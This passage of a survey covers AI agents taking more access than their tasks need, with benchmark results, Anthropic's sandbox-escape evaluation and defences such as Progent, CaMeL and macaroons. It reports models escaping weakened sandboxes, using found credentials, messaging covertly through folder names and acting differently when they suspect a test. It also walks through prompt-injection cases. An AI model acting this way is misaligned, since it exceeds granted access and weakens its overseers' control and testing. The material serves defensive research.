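Combining the two raised Qwen3.5-397B's safe completions to 51.1%, the largest gain in the study. Even under their best condition, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a powerful tool. Unlike the other four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The study records this as an unfinished task, but the owner of a production database would probably prefer it to the use of a powerful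 tool.

The instruction's advice to try again suits this benchmark because an ordinary tool always works the second time. The experiments don't test what an agent does when it can't complete a task with the access it should use. OpenAI's agents were in that situation when they lacked a file or could not solve a benchmark challenge. An agent then has to choose between giving up and seeking more access, and retrying only delays the choice. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are a low-effort addition to controls outside the model and cannot replace them.

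### Vague requests

The requests in ToolPrivBench are fairly clear about what the user wants. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines less clear requests, using skills, which are written job instructions for agents. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management, each with 20 skills at five levels of privilege, from viewing to bulk or administrative control.

In one test, ten models each picked a skill for 600 requests. In the other, they received a skill's full document, including its limits, and picked tools for 1,543 requests. The models did not see the privilege levels. They failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time when choosing a skill and 45.2% to 66.6% of the time when choosing tools.

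The models failed to pick a suitable skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the request was nearly explicit about the authority needed, and in 75.3% to 87.3% when its wording suggested a broader job than necessary. In the tool test, failure rates were similarly high when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details.

Li and colleagues conclude that models treat stated limits as advice. The tool test partly supports this, since the models were shown the limits and still exceeded them. But the headline rates overstate how often models took more access than they needed, for several reasons.

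In the tool test, empty or unreadable answers count as failures, although they grant no extra access. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of the ten models, at 66.6%, but such answers made up 22.8 percentage points of that. It made over-privileged choices in 43.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten. This also undermines the claim that the GPT models became less safe with size, because the smaller GPT-5.4-mini failed less often than GPT-5.4 but made over-privileged choices more often, in 58.8% of cases.

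The tool test also counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in that answer. When a request's wording suggests a broad job, a model that takes it literally counts as overreaching, though some people would read the request the same way. Li and colleagues regard such wording as normal in real use, which is plausible, but they wrote the requests for the benchmark and do not report how often real users write this way.

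Results depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was over-privileged in about 2% of scenarios on ToolPrivBench but in 56.0% of its tool choices on FORTIS, so a company could not predict the model's behavior from either figure alone.

### Anthropic's weakened sandboxes

Both benchmarks made all the tools available to the agent. Anthropic has tested what its models do when the additional access lies outside their sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish.

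The evaluation uses 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task may be urgent or involve searching for something, but it never includes an instruction or permission to leave the sandbox. A secure outer sandbox isolates the experiment from real systems. The models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products.

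Anthropic records whether the model reaches outside or tries to, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it had any reasonable justification. Anthropic classifies unjustified use as misaligned.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 杨, misaligned use also fell, from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. But these newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

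Pogorelec's figures probably measure all use, justified or not, because for the newest models they fall between the rate of reaching outside and the rate of misaligned use. The figures appeared two weeks before Anthropic's full account of Siren, so the scenarios may have differed somewhat.

Which rate matters most depends on what is outside the sandbox. If it is a program that could delete a database, the low rate of use matters most, and it is encouraging. If it is a file of passwords, the 21% to 32% rate is more relevant because reading the file already exposes them, although that rate includes failed attempts. In a similar incident outside Siren, which Anthropic disclosed and rated as low in severity, an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment.

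Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. This suggests that some models had been unsure where the boundary was. The effect may be weaker in very long tasks, since Mythos 5 soon disregarded reminders about scope in Anthropic's replays of the model's PyPI attack.

Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. Its researchers think training on examples of staying within limits may have contributed. That would be the reverse of OpenAI's account of how its agents learned to break out.

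### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from models that noticed the bait. UK AISI's researchers had the same concern about Opus 5.5's good behaviour in their replays.

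The Anthropic and AISI incidents showed that suspicion does not always make a model more careful. A model that thinks a sandbox is fake may hold back because it believes someone is watching, or go ahead because it believes nobody can get hurt, so the measured rate could be too low or too high.

The newest models often reached beyond the access they needed, which is slight evidence that they were not simply performing for the examiners. A model trying to look good would presumably have stayed within that access, though it may not have thought that looking around would count against it.

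### Small rates over many runs

Even a very low rate of misuse can matter when a company runs many agents. Suppose an agent misuses outside access in 0.1% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all pass without incident is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one incident is about 63%. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one incident is more than 99.99%.

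Siren found a misaligned-use rate of about 0.1% for Mythos 5 after Anthropic combined the sandbox description, a tool for reporting faults and an automatic check on each action. The rate for the other five models fell to 0%, according to 杨. Even if each of those models completed 1,700 independent scenarios without misusing anything, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.2%. However, the scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

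Real runs are unlikely to be independent, because many share a model, a prompt and an environment. If one environment in 100 has a weakness, and agents misuse it in 10% of the runs there, the average incident rate is still 0.1%. But a company that does all its 1,000 runs in a single environment has a 99% chance of no incidents and a 1% chance of about 100. It is much less likely to have any incident than the simple calculation suggests, but would have many more if it did. Anthropic's four incidents partly fit this pattern, since all happened in environments that one partner had built.

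When agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did, they can also go beyond the access they need more often. A test of agents working alone would miss this increase.

A falling rate does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. A company that ran about 13 times as many agents would have about as many incidents at a rate of 3.1% as it had at 39%. The damage from each incident can also grow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. By May 2026, the company was routinely giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

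## Limiting an agent's permissions to its current task

Training and instructions make a model less likely to misuse its access, but cannot guarantee that it never will. Software outside the model can block a request whatever the model decides, as long as the agent cannot tamper with that software. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so anyone who took over that code might have been able to disable the check.

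The software also needs information about what the current task requires. Companies often give an agent one fixed set of permissions for everything it might do, but most tasks need only a few of them.

### Five places to cut access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can restrict an agent's access: which tools are shown to the model, whether the agent may make a particular call, which arguments the call may contain, what data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. An argument is a value the agent fills in, such as a repository name or an email recipient. A sub-agent is another agent that the first one starts to do part of the job.

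Many systems limit only which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that the default settings of common agent frameworks treat showing a tool to the model as authorising what the model does with it. An agent that needs to email one colleague may then be able to email anyone.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that with an older type of GitHub token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The task needs two read-only tools in one repository.

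| Level | Granted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model sees | One tool that lists issues and one that reads them | The other 38 or so, including all 16 that can make changes |
| Calls | Calls to those two tools until the summary is finished | Any other call, even if the model guesses the name of a hidden tool |
| Arguments | This repository and its open issues | Closed issues and all the user's other repositories |
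| Data returned | Titles, visible text and comments | Text hidden from human readers, and any passwords or tokens that people pasted in |
| Sub-agents | The text of the issues to summarise, and no tools | The main agent's token and its right to fetch more issues |

The tool that reads public issues can also read private ones, so hiding tools would not be enough here. The limit on arguments prevents the agent from using that tool to read private issues. A token that can only read this repository would back up the first three levels, since GitHub would reject other requests even if the agent's own checks failed.

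At any level, text in an issue could still lead the agent to write a misleading summary, because the agent has to read issues and write about them to do the job. The user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. Somebody would have to draw up a new table for every task, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

### Progent: rules for every tool call

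*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and allows or forbids calls whose arguments meet certain conditions. For the summary task, a rule could allow the agent to read issues only if the repository is the one the user named. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

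A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before seeing any outside text. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice, and the first rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

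Alice's request and the planted one both reach the agent as text in an email, and the model drafting the rules might accept either. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that can work out whether one set of conditions lies entirely within another. The solver checks whether the new rules *P′* allow only calls that the current rules *P* already allow, written *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*, where *A(P)* is the set of calls that *P* allows. If so, Progent applies the new rules at once. If they would allow even one new call, the change needs approval, however many other calls it removes. Adding Slack needs approval, but restricting the messages to the user's own Slack name afterwards does not. A proposal to let the agent send email would need approval again.

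Progent can therefore guarantee that the set of calls an agent is permitted to make never grows without approval, but the first rules may still be wrong or the approver may choose badly.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

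In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore prevented nothing, and the low attack success rates mainly show how well a language model can write the rules. Rules that the model wrote once from the user's request and never changed cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Later models resist planted text better on their own, so Progent has fewer successful attacks to prevent. For example, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

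According to Shi and colleagues, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. They give no figure for delay, but Progent must add some because it queries a language model at the start of a task and again after every tool call. They also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, which an agent already allowed to book hotels could book without further permission.

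### AgenTRIM: checking the tools first

Rules about tools are only useful if the list of tools is accurate. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds this list before the agent goes into service. The system reads the agent's code to find possible tools, then runs the agent in a controlled environment with prompts meant to trigger each one. It keeps the tools that ran and writes new descriptions based on what they did. It replaces the original descriptions because agents read them, and a tool's author can plant instructions in them. Across 500 agents built from a pool of 20 tools, the system missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that weren't there. In a separate test, instructions planted in tool descriptions stopped working once the system had rewritten the descriptions.

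AgenTRIM then labels each tool as high-risk if it makes lasting changes or low-risk if it only reads, by default. At each step of a task, the agent proposes one or more calls. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step. A second language model judges each high-risk call using a short summary of the task's progress. It does not see the agent's reasoning, which could mislead it.

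AgenTRIM depends more on its judge than the word "filtering" suggests, because it takes the list of permitted high-risk tools from the agent's own proposal. If planted text leads an agent to propose only a payment, the filter passes the call on, and only the judge can stop it. The summary that the judge reads also draws on what the tools returned, so some of the planted text could reach the judge too.

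*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes designs that rely on a language model to confine an agent because they lack "rigorous security guarantees", and handwritten policies because they require security expertise. It proposes a framework for agents working in users' accounts that is meant to avoid both. The first criticism applies directly to AgenTRIM's judge. It applies less to Progent, where a language model drafts the rules but cannot expand them without approval.

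Even so, AgenTRIM let fewer attacks through on the AgentDojo benchmark than the four defences that come with it, and completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. Betser and colleagues tested it on 97 legitimate tasks and 629 versions of them with planted attacks. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

Betser and colleagues also report that Progent clearly reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, which contradicts Shi and colleagues. Betser's team took its figures from the Progent paper as it stood in January 2026 and did not run the system. Shi and colleagues revised the paper in May, so the comparison may not apply to the current version.

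AgenTRIM restricts tools that change data much more than tools that read it. With its default labels, the agent doing the issue summary could still read every repository the token covers, including private ones. The judge would intervene only when the agent tried to publish something, which may be too late if the agent has already read a password. A company could label some reading tools as high-risk, but it would have to know in advance which ones could expose secrets.

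### Choosing permissions when the task arrives

An agent under Progent or AgenTRIM may still hold a powerful token, but checks limit how the agent can use it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that decides, before the agent starts work, which credentials to give it.

The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. First, the permission must fall within a fixed limit for the department. Next, a classifier, which is a small language model trained only for this purpose, predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. Finally, rules forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. For example, outside the data team, an agent that can read the database may not also send requests to the web.

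Noyan used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission 1 to 3 points according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31. The department limits alone removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. With the classifier, which limits permissions to those the task needs, the system removed 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

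However, the score also rises when the system removes permissions the agent needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the whole system did so in 23%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its average precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that were necessary, at 0.90 or more. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan tested as an alternative classifier, withheld at least one necessary permission in only 11% of tasks at the standard setting, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained classifier.

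Noyan considers a missing permission the safer mistake because it gives an attacker nothing to use. That is true of an outside attacker, but the agent itself may look for a substitute, as agents at OpenAI and PocketOS did. If about a quarter of tasks start with a permission missing, the agent needs an easy way to stop and ask for it.

The rules against combining certain permissions removed no access while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, the rules reduced three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Almost all of these tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules during the task, when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

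All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study does not show how the system performs under attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if someone tampered with the task description. The study also did not measure the delay, though a model this small should add well under a second.

### Can an agent misuse a credential it does not have?

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, an earlier paper on the same design, Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it was never given, however clever or evasive it is. This is true of that particular credential. Withholding a credential is also a stronger protection than an instruction, because no planted text can persuade an agent to present a token it does not have.

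But withholding a credential may not protect what it gives access to, because the agent could reach it another way. The PocketOS agent found another token in a file, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server they were allowed to use.

Noyan goes further in the later paper and concludes that a withheld credential "won't exist in the system". This is true only if the company creates credentials for each task and leaves no other copies where the agent can find them. In a company that has stored tokens in settings files for years, an agent that starts a task with no credentials can still find some.

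The same gap affects any system that adds up an agent's permissions. Parkinson and colleagues explain that a program that issues credentials can count only the access it has granted, so it misses a token that a tool has kept from earlier work or a confused deputy that will act on the agent's behalf. Their own proposal assumes that every route to a resource goes through the issuer, which they call their most demanding assumption. Withholding credentials is still worthwhile, but a company also has to remove old ones and restrict what shared services will do for the agent.

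### Requests that do not state what they need

The issue summary is an easy case because the user names the repository and the action. A request like "Fix the build" doesn't specify which files or services the agent will need. In the Progent example, nobody can know which permissions the agent needs until it has read Alice's email, and by then the request for more access depends on text the user didn't write.

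PAuth, another design that Surapani and colleagues review, ties authorisation to the operations a task requires. They point out that a task can reasonably be divided into operations in more than one way, and that the field lacks agreed criteria for judging the division. Shi and colleagues warn that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to allow more than the task needs.

Permissions can also be too broad. In Noyan's test, permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the excess risk that the classifier left, because it covered harmless and sensitive records alike. A better classifier could not solve this, since both kinds of record had the same label. The company would have to split the permission in two and keep track of which records each one covered.

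Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege on the premise that nobody can predict an agent's needs exactly. An agent starts with very little access and can get more for a limited time, within boundaries set by its owner. Each temporary grant uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. The agent can see how much each grant would use, so it has a reason to choose the less powerful tool and to give up access early.

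The price depends on how powerful the access is and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination: untrusted text, private data and a way to affect the outside world in one session. In the paper's example, read access to a repository has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrator access 9. If a session already has a fraction *φ* of the three forbidden properties, the issuer multiplies the price by *1/(1 − φ)*, which is 1.5 after one property and 3 after two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. An agent that has read public issues therefore pays 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code of a public repository. If it also requests write access to the code, it pays (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Repeated requests raise the price further.

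The session keeps the properties after the access ends, because the agent may still have the information it read. Keeping them also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception.

In a simulated attack, planted text tells an agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent can read eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget runs out, but it never gets permission to publish. The code stays private because the system bans the combination of reading private code and publishing. Limiting the amount of access would not have been enough, since an agent can copy a repository in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and have not tested the idea on real agents, which may ignore the prices.

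### Asking people too often

When an agent needs more access than the software will grant, a person usually has to decide. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to a company figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that the users were careless. But people who see one harmless request after another have little reason to read the next one closely. This problem, called approval fatigue, is dangerous because an attack needs only one approval.

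A system can reduce the problem by asking for approval less often. With Progent, only 6% of rule changes needed approval on AgentDojo. At that rate, if the rules for a large company's agents changed 500 times a day, staff would still have to answer about 30 requests a day.

Shi and colleagues tested the two extremes of user behaviour. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when Progent approved everything and never when a careful person reviewed the rules. The difference is small because planted text seldom influenced the model drafting the rules, even when attackers targeted the drafting process. However, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never approve a rule allowing payments to any recipient, whereas a tired reviewer might not notice such a rule.

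Clearer approval prompts also help. In the elastic simulation, the issuer combines all requests for repositories beyond the agent's remaining allowance into one prompt, so the owner can see that an agent supposed to be summarising issues is asking for 22 private repositories. Parkinson and colleagues want the issuer to write the prompt's explanation from its own records, because planted text could influence the agent's account of why it needs the access.

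### Who has to set the limits

International guidance from a 2026 scientific meeting in Singapore divides responsibility for limiting agents' permissions among the organisations involved. It advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, and to prohibit some actions entirely. It also advises them to check access before each tool runs and limit how often an agent can call tools, which makes attempts to gain more access easier to notice.

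Companies that deploy agents should tailor these limits to their own work, require new authorisation for anything outside them, and avoid giving agents excessive rights on the machines where they run. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

This division is sensible because a developer cannot know which old tokens a customer has left on a computer. But the advice on least privilege does not cover the services that issue tokens. The other parties can narrow access only as far as those services allow, as the PocketOS case showed.

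## Security by capabilities: CaMeL and tokens that can only be narrowed

PocketOS apparently could not have limited its token to domain changes, because Railway offered no token that narrow. With most credentials, only the issuing service can decide what they cover. Capability-based security lets a program pass on part of its access without asking the issuer. Computer scientists proposed the idea in the 1960s for programs sharing one machine, and researchers are now adapting it to agents. Some attach restrictions to the data an agent handles, while others build them into the tokens that agents and services pass to each other.

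### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems decide on access by checking who is asking. Each file has an access list of the users and programs that may use it, and when a program names a file, the system looks for that program or its user on the list. The name itself carries no permission, which made Tymshare's compiler a confused deputy. In a capability system, a program needs a capability even to refer to a resource, and whatever holds the capability may use the resource.

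The strictest version is the object-capability model, which treats programs, files and connections as objects. One object can affect another only through a reference it holds. An object can get a reference in four ways. Suppose a company's control program sets up an assistant to sort mail.

- Initial conditions: an object may already hold references when the system starts. The control program starts with references to the mailbox and the payroll database.
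- Parenthood: an object that creates another gets the only reference to it. The control program creates the assistant, and nothing else can contact the assistant yet.
- Endowment: the creator can give the new object some of its own references. The control program gives the assistant the mailbox but not the payroll database.
- Introduction: an object with references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. The control program could use this later to give the assistant the payroll database.

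The assistant cannot search for the database or guess its name. Text in an email could give the assistant access only by causing something that already holds a reference to the database to pass that reference on.

These rules help answer the question Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara. If no chain of references connects an object to the database, that object can never gain access to it, even if every program misbehaves. In the example, a chain runs through the control program, so payroll is safe only if that program behaves correctly. Unlike a language model, the control program can be short, ordinary code that an analyst can read.

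Access lists make it easier to find out who can use a file, because an administrator can read the list. Capabilities for the same file may be scattered across dozens of programs.

### Capsicum

FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has included a capability system called Capsicum since version 9.0. Capsicum builds on file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to files it has opened. The operating system records what each number refers to in memory the program can't change, so the program can't get new access by making up a number.

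A program starts normally, opens the files it needs and then enters capability mode, where it loses its user's general permissions and cannot open files by name. It keeps the descriptors it already has, which can be restricted (for example, to reading only). Other programs can send it more.

This would solve the problem Miller and Shapiro described in the Unix copy command. If a trusted program opened the two files and passed their descriptors to the copy command, the command would need access to nothing else.

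An agent is harder to confine this way because nobody knows at the start which files it will need. A trusted program would have to check each request during the task and open the files it allows. Capsicum also restricts access only on the local machine. It can control whether an agent holds a network connection, but the remote service controls what the agent may do over it.

### How CaMeL divides the work

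Capsicum would not stop an agent from emailing a stranger a file that it had good reason to read. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is meant to prevent this kind of misuse. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as splitting an agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program.

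The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It does this without reading any emails, web pages or other untrusted material. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that material and returns a value in a fixed form, such as an email address.

The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the code the privileged model wrote, makes the tool calls and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, it passes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call.

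Simon Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023. By itself, it prevents planted text from adding an action to the plan, but the text can still change the data that a planned action uses. CaMeL adds the labels and policies to deal with that.

### One email task

Suppose a user, Dana, asks an agent to send the budget to the address Bob gave in his last email. The privileged model might write a program with these four steps (the labels and policy are invented for illustration).

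| Step | Result | Label or check |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch Bob's last email | The text of the email | Source: an outside sender |
| Ask the quarantined model for the address in it | One email address | Source: the email, through the quarantined model |
| Open the budget | The file | Source: Dana's files. Permitted readers: Dana, Bob and Carol |
| Send the file to the address | A request to send | Policy: the recipient must be a permitted reader of the file |

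Normally the address is Bob's, and the interpreter sends the file. Suppose someone has planted text in the email telling the assistant to delete Dana's files and use a stranger's address. The program has no step that deletes anything, and the quarantined model has no tool for deleting files. That model may still be fooled into returning the stranger's address, which has the right form. The interpreter then blocks the outgoing email because the stranger is not a permitted reader.

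The result depends heavily on the policy. If the planted text gave Carol's address, the agent would send her the file, because she is allowed to read it. A stricter policy could refuse any recipient whose address came from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an address remains untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it from an email. But Dana asked the agent to use an address from untrusted text, so under the stricter policy it could not finish her task without her approval.

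The same design would have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub. A program written from the owner's request to look at the open issues would not have needed to open the private repositories, whatever text an issue contained.

### Labels are not classical capabilities

CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are the labels it attaches to data. A label grants no rights until a policy takes it into account, whereas a classical capability gives the program that holds it the right to use a resource. Surapani and colleagues want systems to track both the passing of authority and the movement of information. Classical capabilities cover the first, and CaMeL's labels are mostly for the second.

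The two kinds therefore protect against different things. A classical capability for one mailbox limits what an agent can ever read, but it does not show that a recipient's address came from a stranger. CaMeL can check where the address came from, but it does not narrow the tokens that the interpreter uses. If one of those tokens covers every repository, a flaw in the interpreter or in a tool could expose them all.

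CaMeL also trusts the user's request and the model that plans from it. Nobody had planted any text at PocketOS. A privileged model facing the same obstacle could have written a program that deleted the volume, and only a policy about deletions would have stopped it.

### Results and cost

CaMeL blocked nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while task performance remained comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Shi and colleagues found that 39.9% of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, though their test may have used a different model and different attacks.

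Progent also stopped almost all of the attacks, so the two designs differ little on the benchmark. They differ more in how they stop an attack. Progent relies on a language model to draft good rules. With CaMeL, text in an email cannot add a step to the program, even if it completely fools the quarantined model.

*ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that it added substantial running time. Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL may need the privileged model to write a program, the interpreter to run it, the quarantined model to process each piece of untrusted text, and the privileged model to write a new program whenever the first one fails. These extra stages may be acceptable for a payment, but they are a lot of work for looking up a meeting time.

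The plan itself is a bigger constraint. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email requests, as in the Progent example, CaMeL's privileged model can only plan for requests it predicts, because it cannot read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where most of the information the agent needs is on pages it has not seen yet. The paper confirms that outside text cannot redirect such an agent as long as the quarantined model has no control over which steps run. It leaves out CaMeL's data policies because a policy may be wrong. Instead, it restricts how the agent can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks inside that model.

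### Gaps in the tracking

A label is useful only if the interpreter attaches it to everything that untrusted text has influenced. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), *The LLMbda Calculus* criticised CaMeL for missing some of this influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents and accepts that its own version has the same fault. Suppose a program sets a variable to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable stays "routine" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on what the email said.

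*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a leak in the retry loop. When a program fails, the privileged model writes another, so untrusted text that can cause a failure may influence a model that is supposed to be isolated from it. The paper proposes a small formal language and proves that, in this language, changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also recommends replacing Python with a stricter language, because features such as variables whose type can change make programs hard to analyse before they run.

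Untrusted data can still influence what a program does, even with perfect labels. If Dana's program books a room when Bob accepts and cancels the meeting when he declines, Bob's email determines which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering and permits it. That seems reasonable, since Dana authorised both outcomes and the task would be pointless if Bob's answer had no effect. The person who approves a plan should therefore be comfortable with every branch.

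Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness. CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. It may also run a long analysis before a check shows that the last step needs an approval nobody planned for.

CaMeLoT, their extension, checks the program before any tool runs. It gives each value one of four levels of trust, and a value computed from *x* and *y* takes the less trusted of their levels. It then converts the program into a diagram of every order in which the steps could happen, and a standard tool called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might require the incident team's approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives a description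 of that path and tries to repair the program. The diagram can include paths that would never occur, particularly through loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

All these systems assume that agents can communicate only through channels the interpreter controls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* warns that this assumption may fail as agents become more strategic. OpenAI's agents had already found an unintended channel by writing messages to one another in folder names.

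### Macaroons

CaMeL governs what happens inside one agent or a group of agents that share its design. When an agent calls an outside service, that service normally receives only a token. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, tokens whose holder can narrow the access they grant but not widen it.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature. The service that issues it computes the first signature, *s₀ = H(k, identifier)*, where *k* is the service's secret key and *H* is a one-way function. To add a restriction *c₁*, such as "this project only", the holder computes *s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)* and passes on the identifier, the restriction and *s₁*, but not *s₀*. The next holder can add *c₂* by computing *s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)*. The service repeats the calculation from its secret key and accepts the macaroon if the signatures match and the request meets every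 restriction. To remove *c₂*, someone would need *s₁*, which they cannot work out from *s₂*.

PocketOS could have restricted a token like this to domain changes before saving it to a file, and the agent that found it could not have used it to delete anything. Railway would still have had to write software to enforce the restriction, and the original, unrestricted token would have remained dangerous wherever PocketOS kept it.

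Holders can narrow a macaroon without contacting the issuer, which suits agents that start other agents. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons for this because, it argues, the alternatives require every agent in a chain to go back to one central service. *AIP* (2026), which proposes its own protocol, considers macaroons a good fit within a single organisation that trusts all the services checking them. This trust is necessary because any service that can check a macaroon with the secret key can also create one.

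*AIP* also calls the restrictions too simple to express time limits, budgets or conditions on a tool's arguments. It overstates the problem with time limits, since *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes them as a typical macaroon restriction. Budgets are harder because a token cannot record how often its copies have been used, so the service has to keep count. The same paper notes that a macaroon shows the final set of restrictions but not who delegated to whom, which an investigator would want to know after an attack like those on ServiceNow and GitHub.

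### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

OAuth has no equivalent way for a holder to narrow a token. Instead, the holder can use token exchange, which means sending the token to the server that issues tokens and asking for a different one. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents and their tools could use token exchange. It recommends that a tool never forward the token it received from an agent to another service, because every program that handles the token could leak or misuse it.

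Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a £40 kettle. The chain could have three tokens, each allowing less than the one before. The details are invented, but the exchanges follow the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

| Token | Who holds it | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
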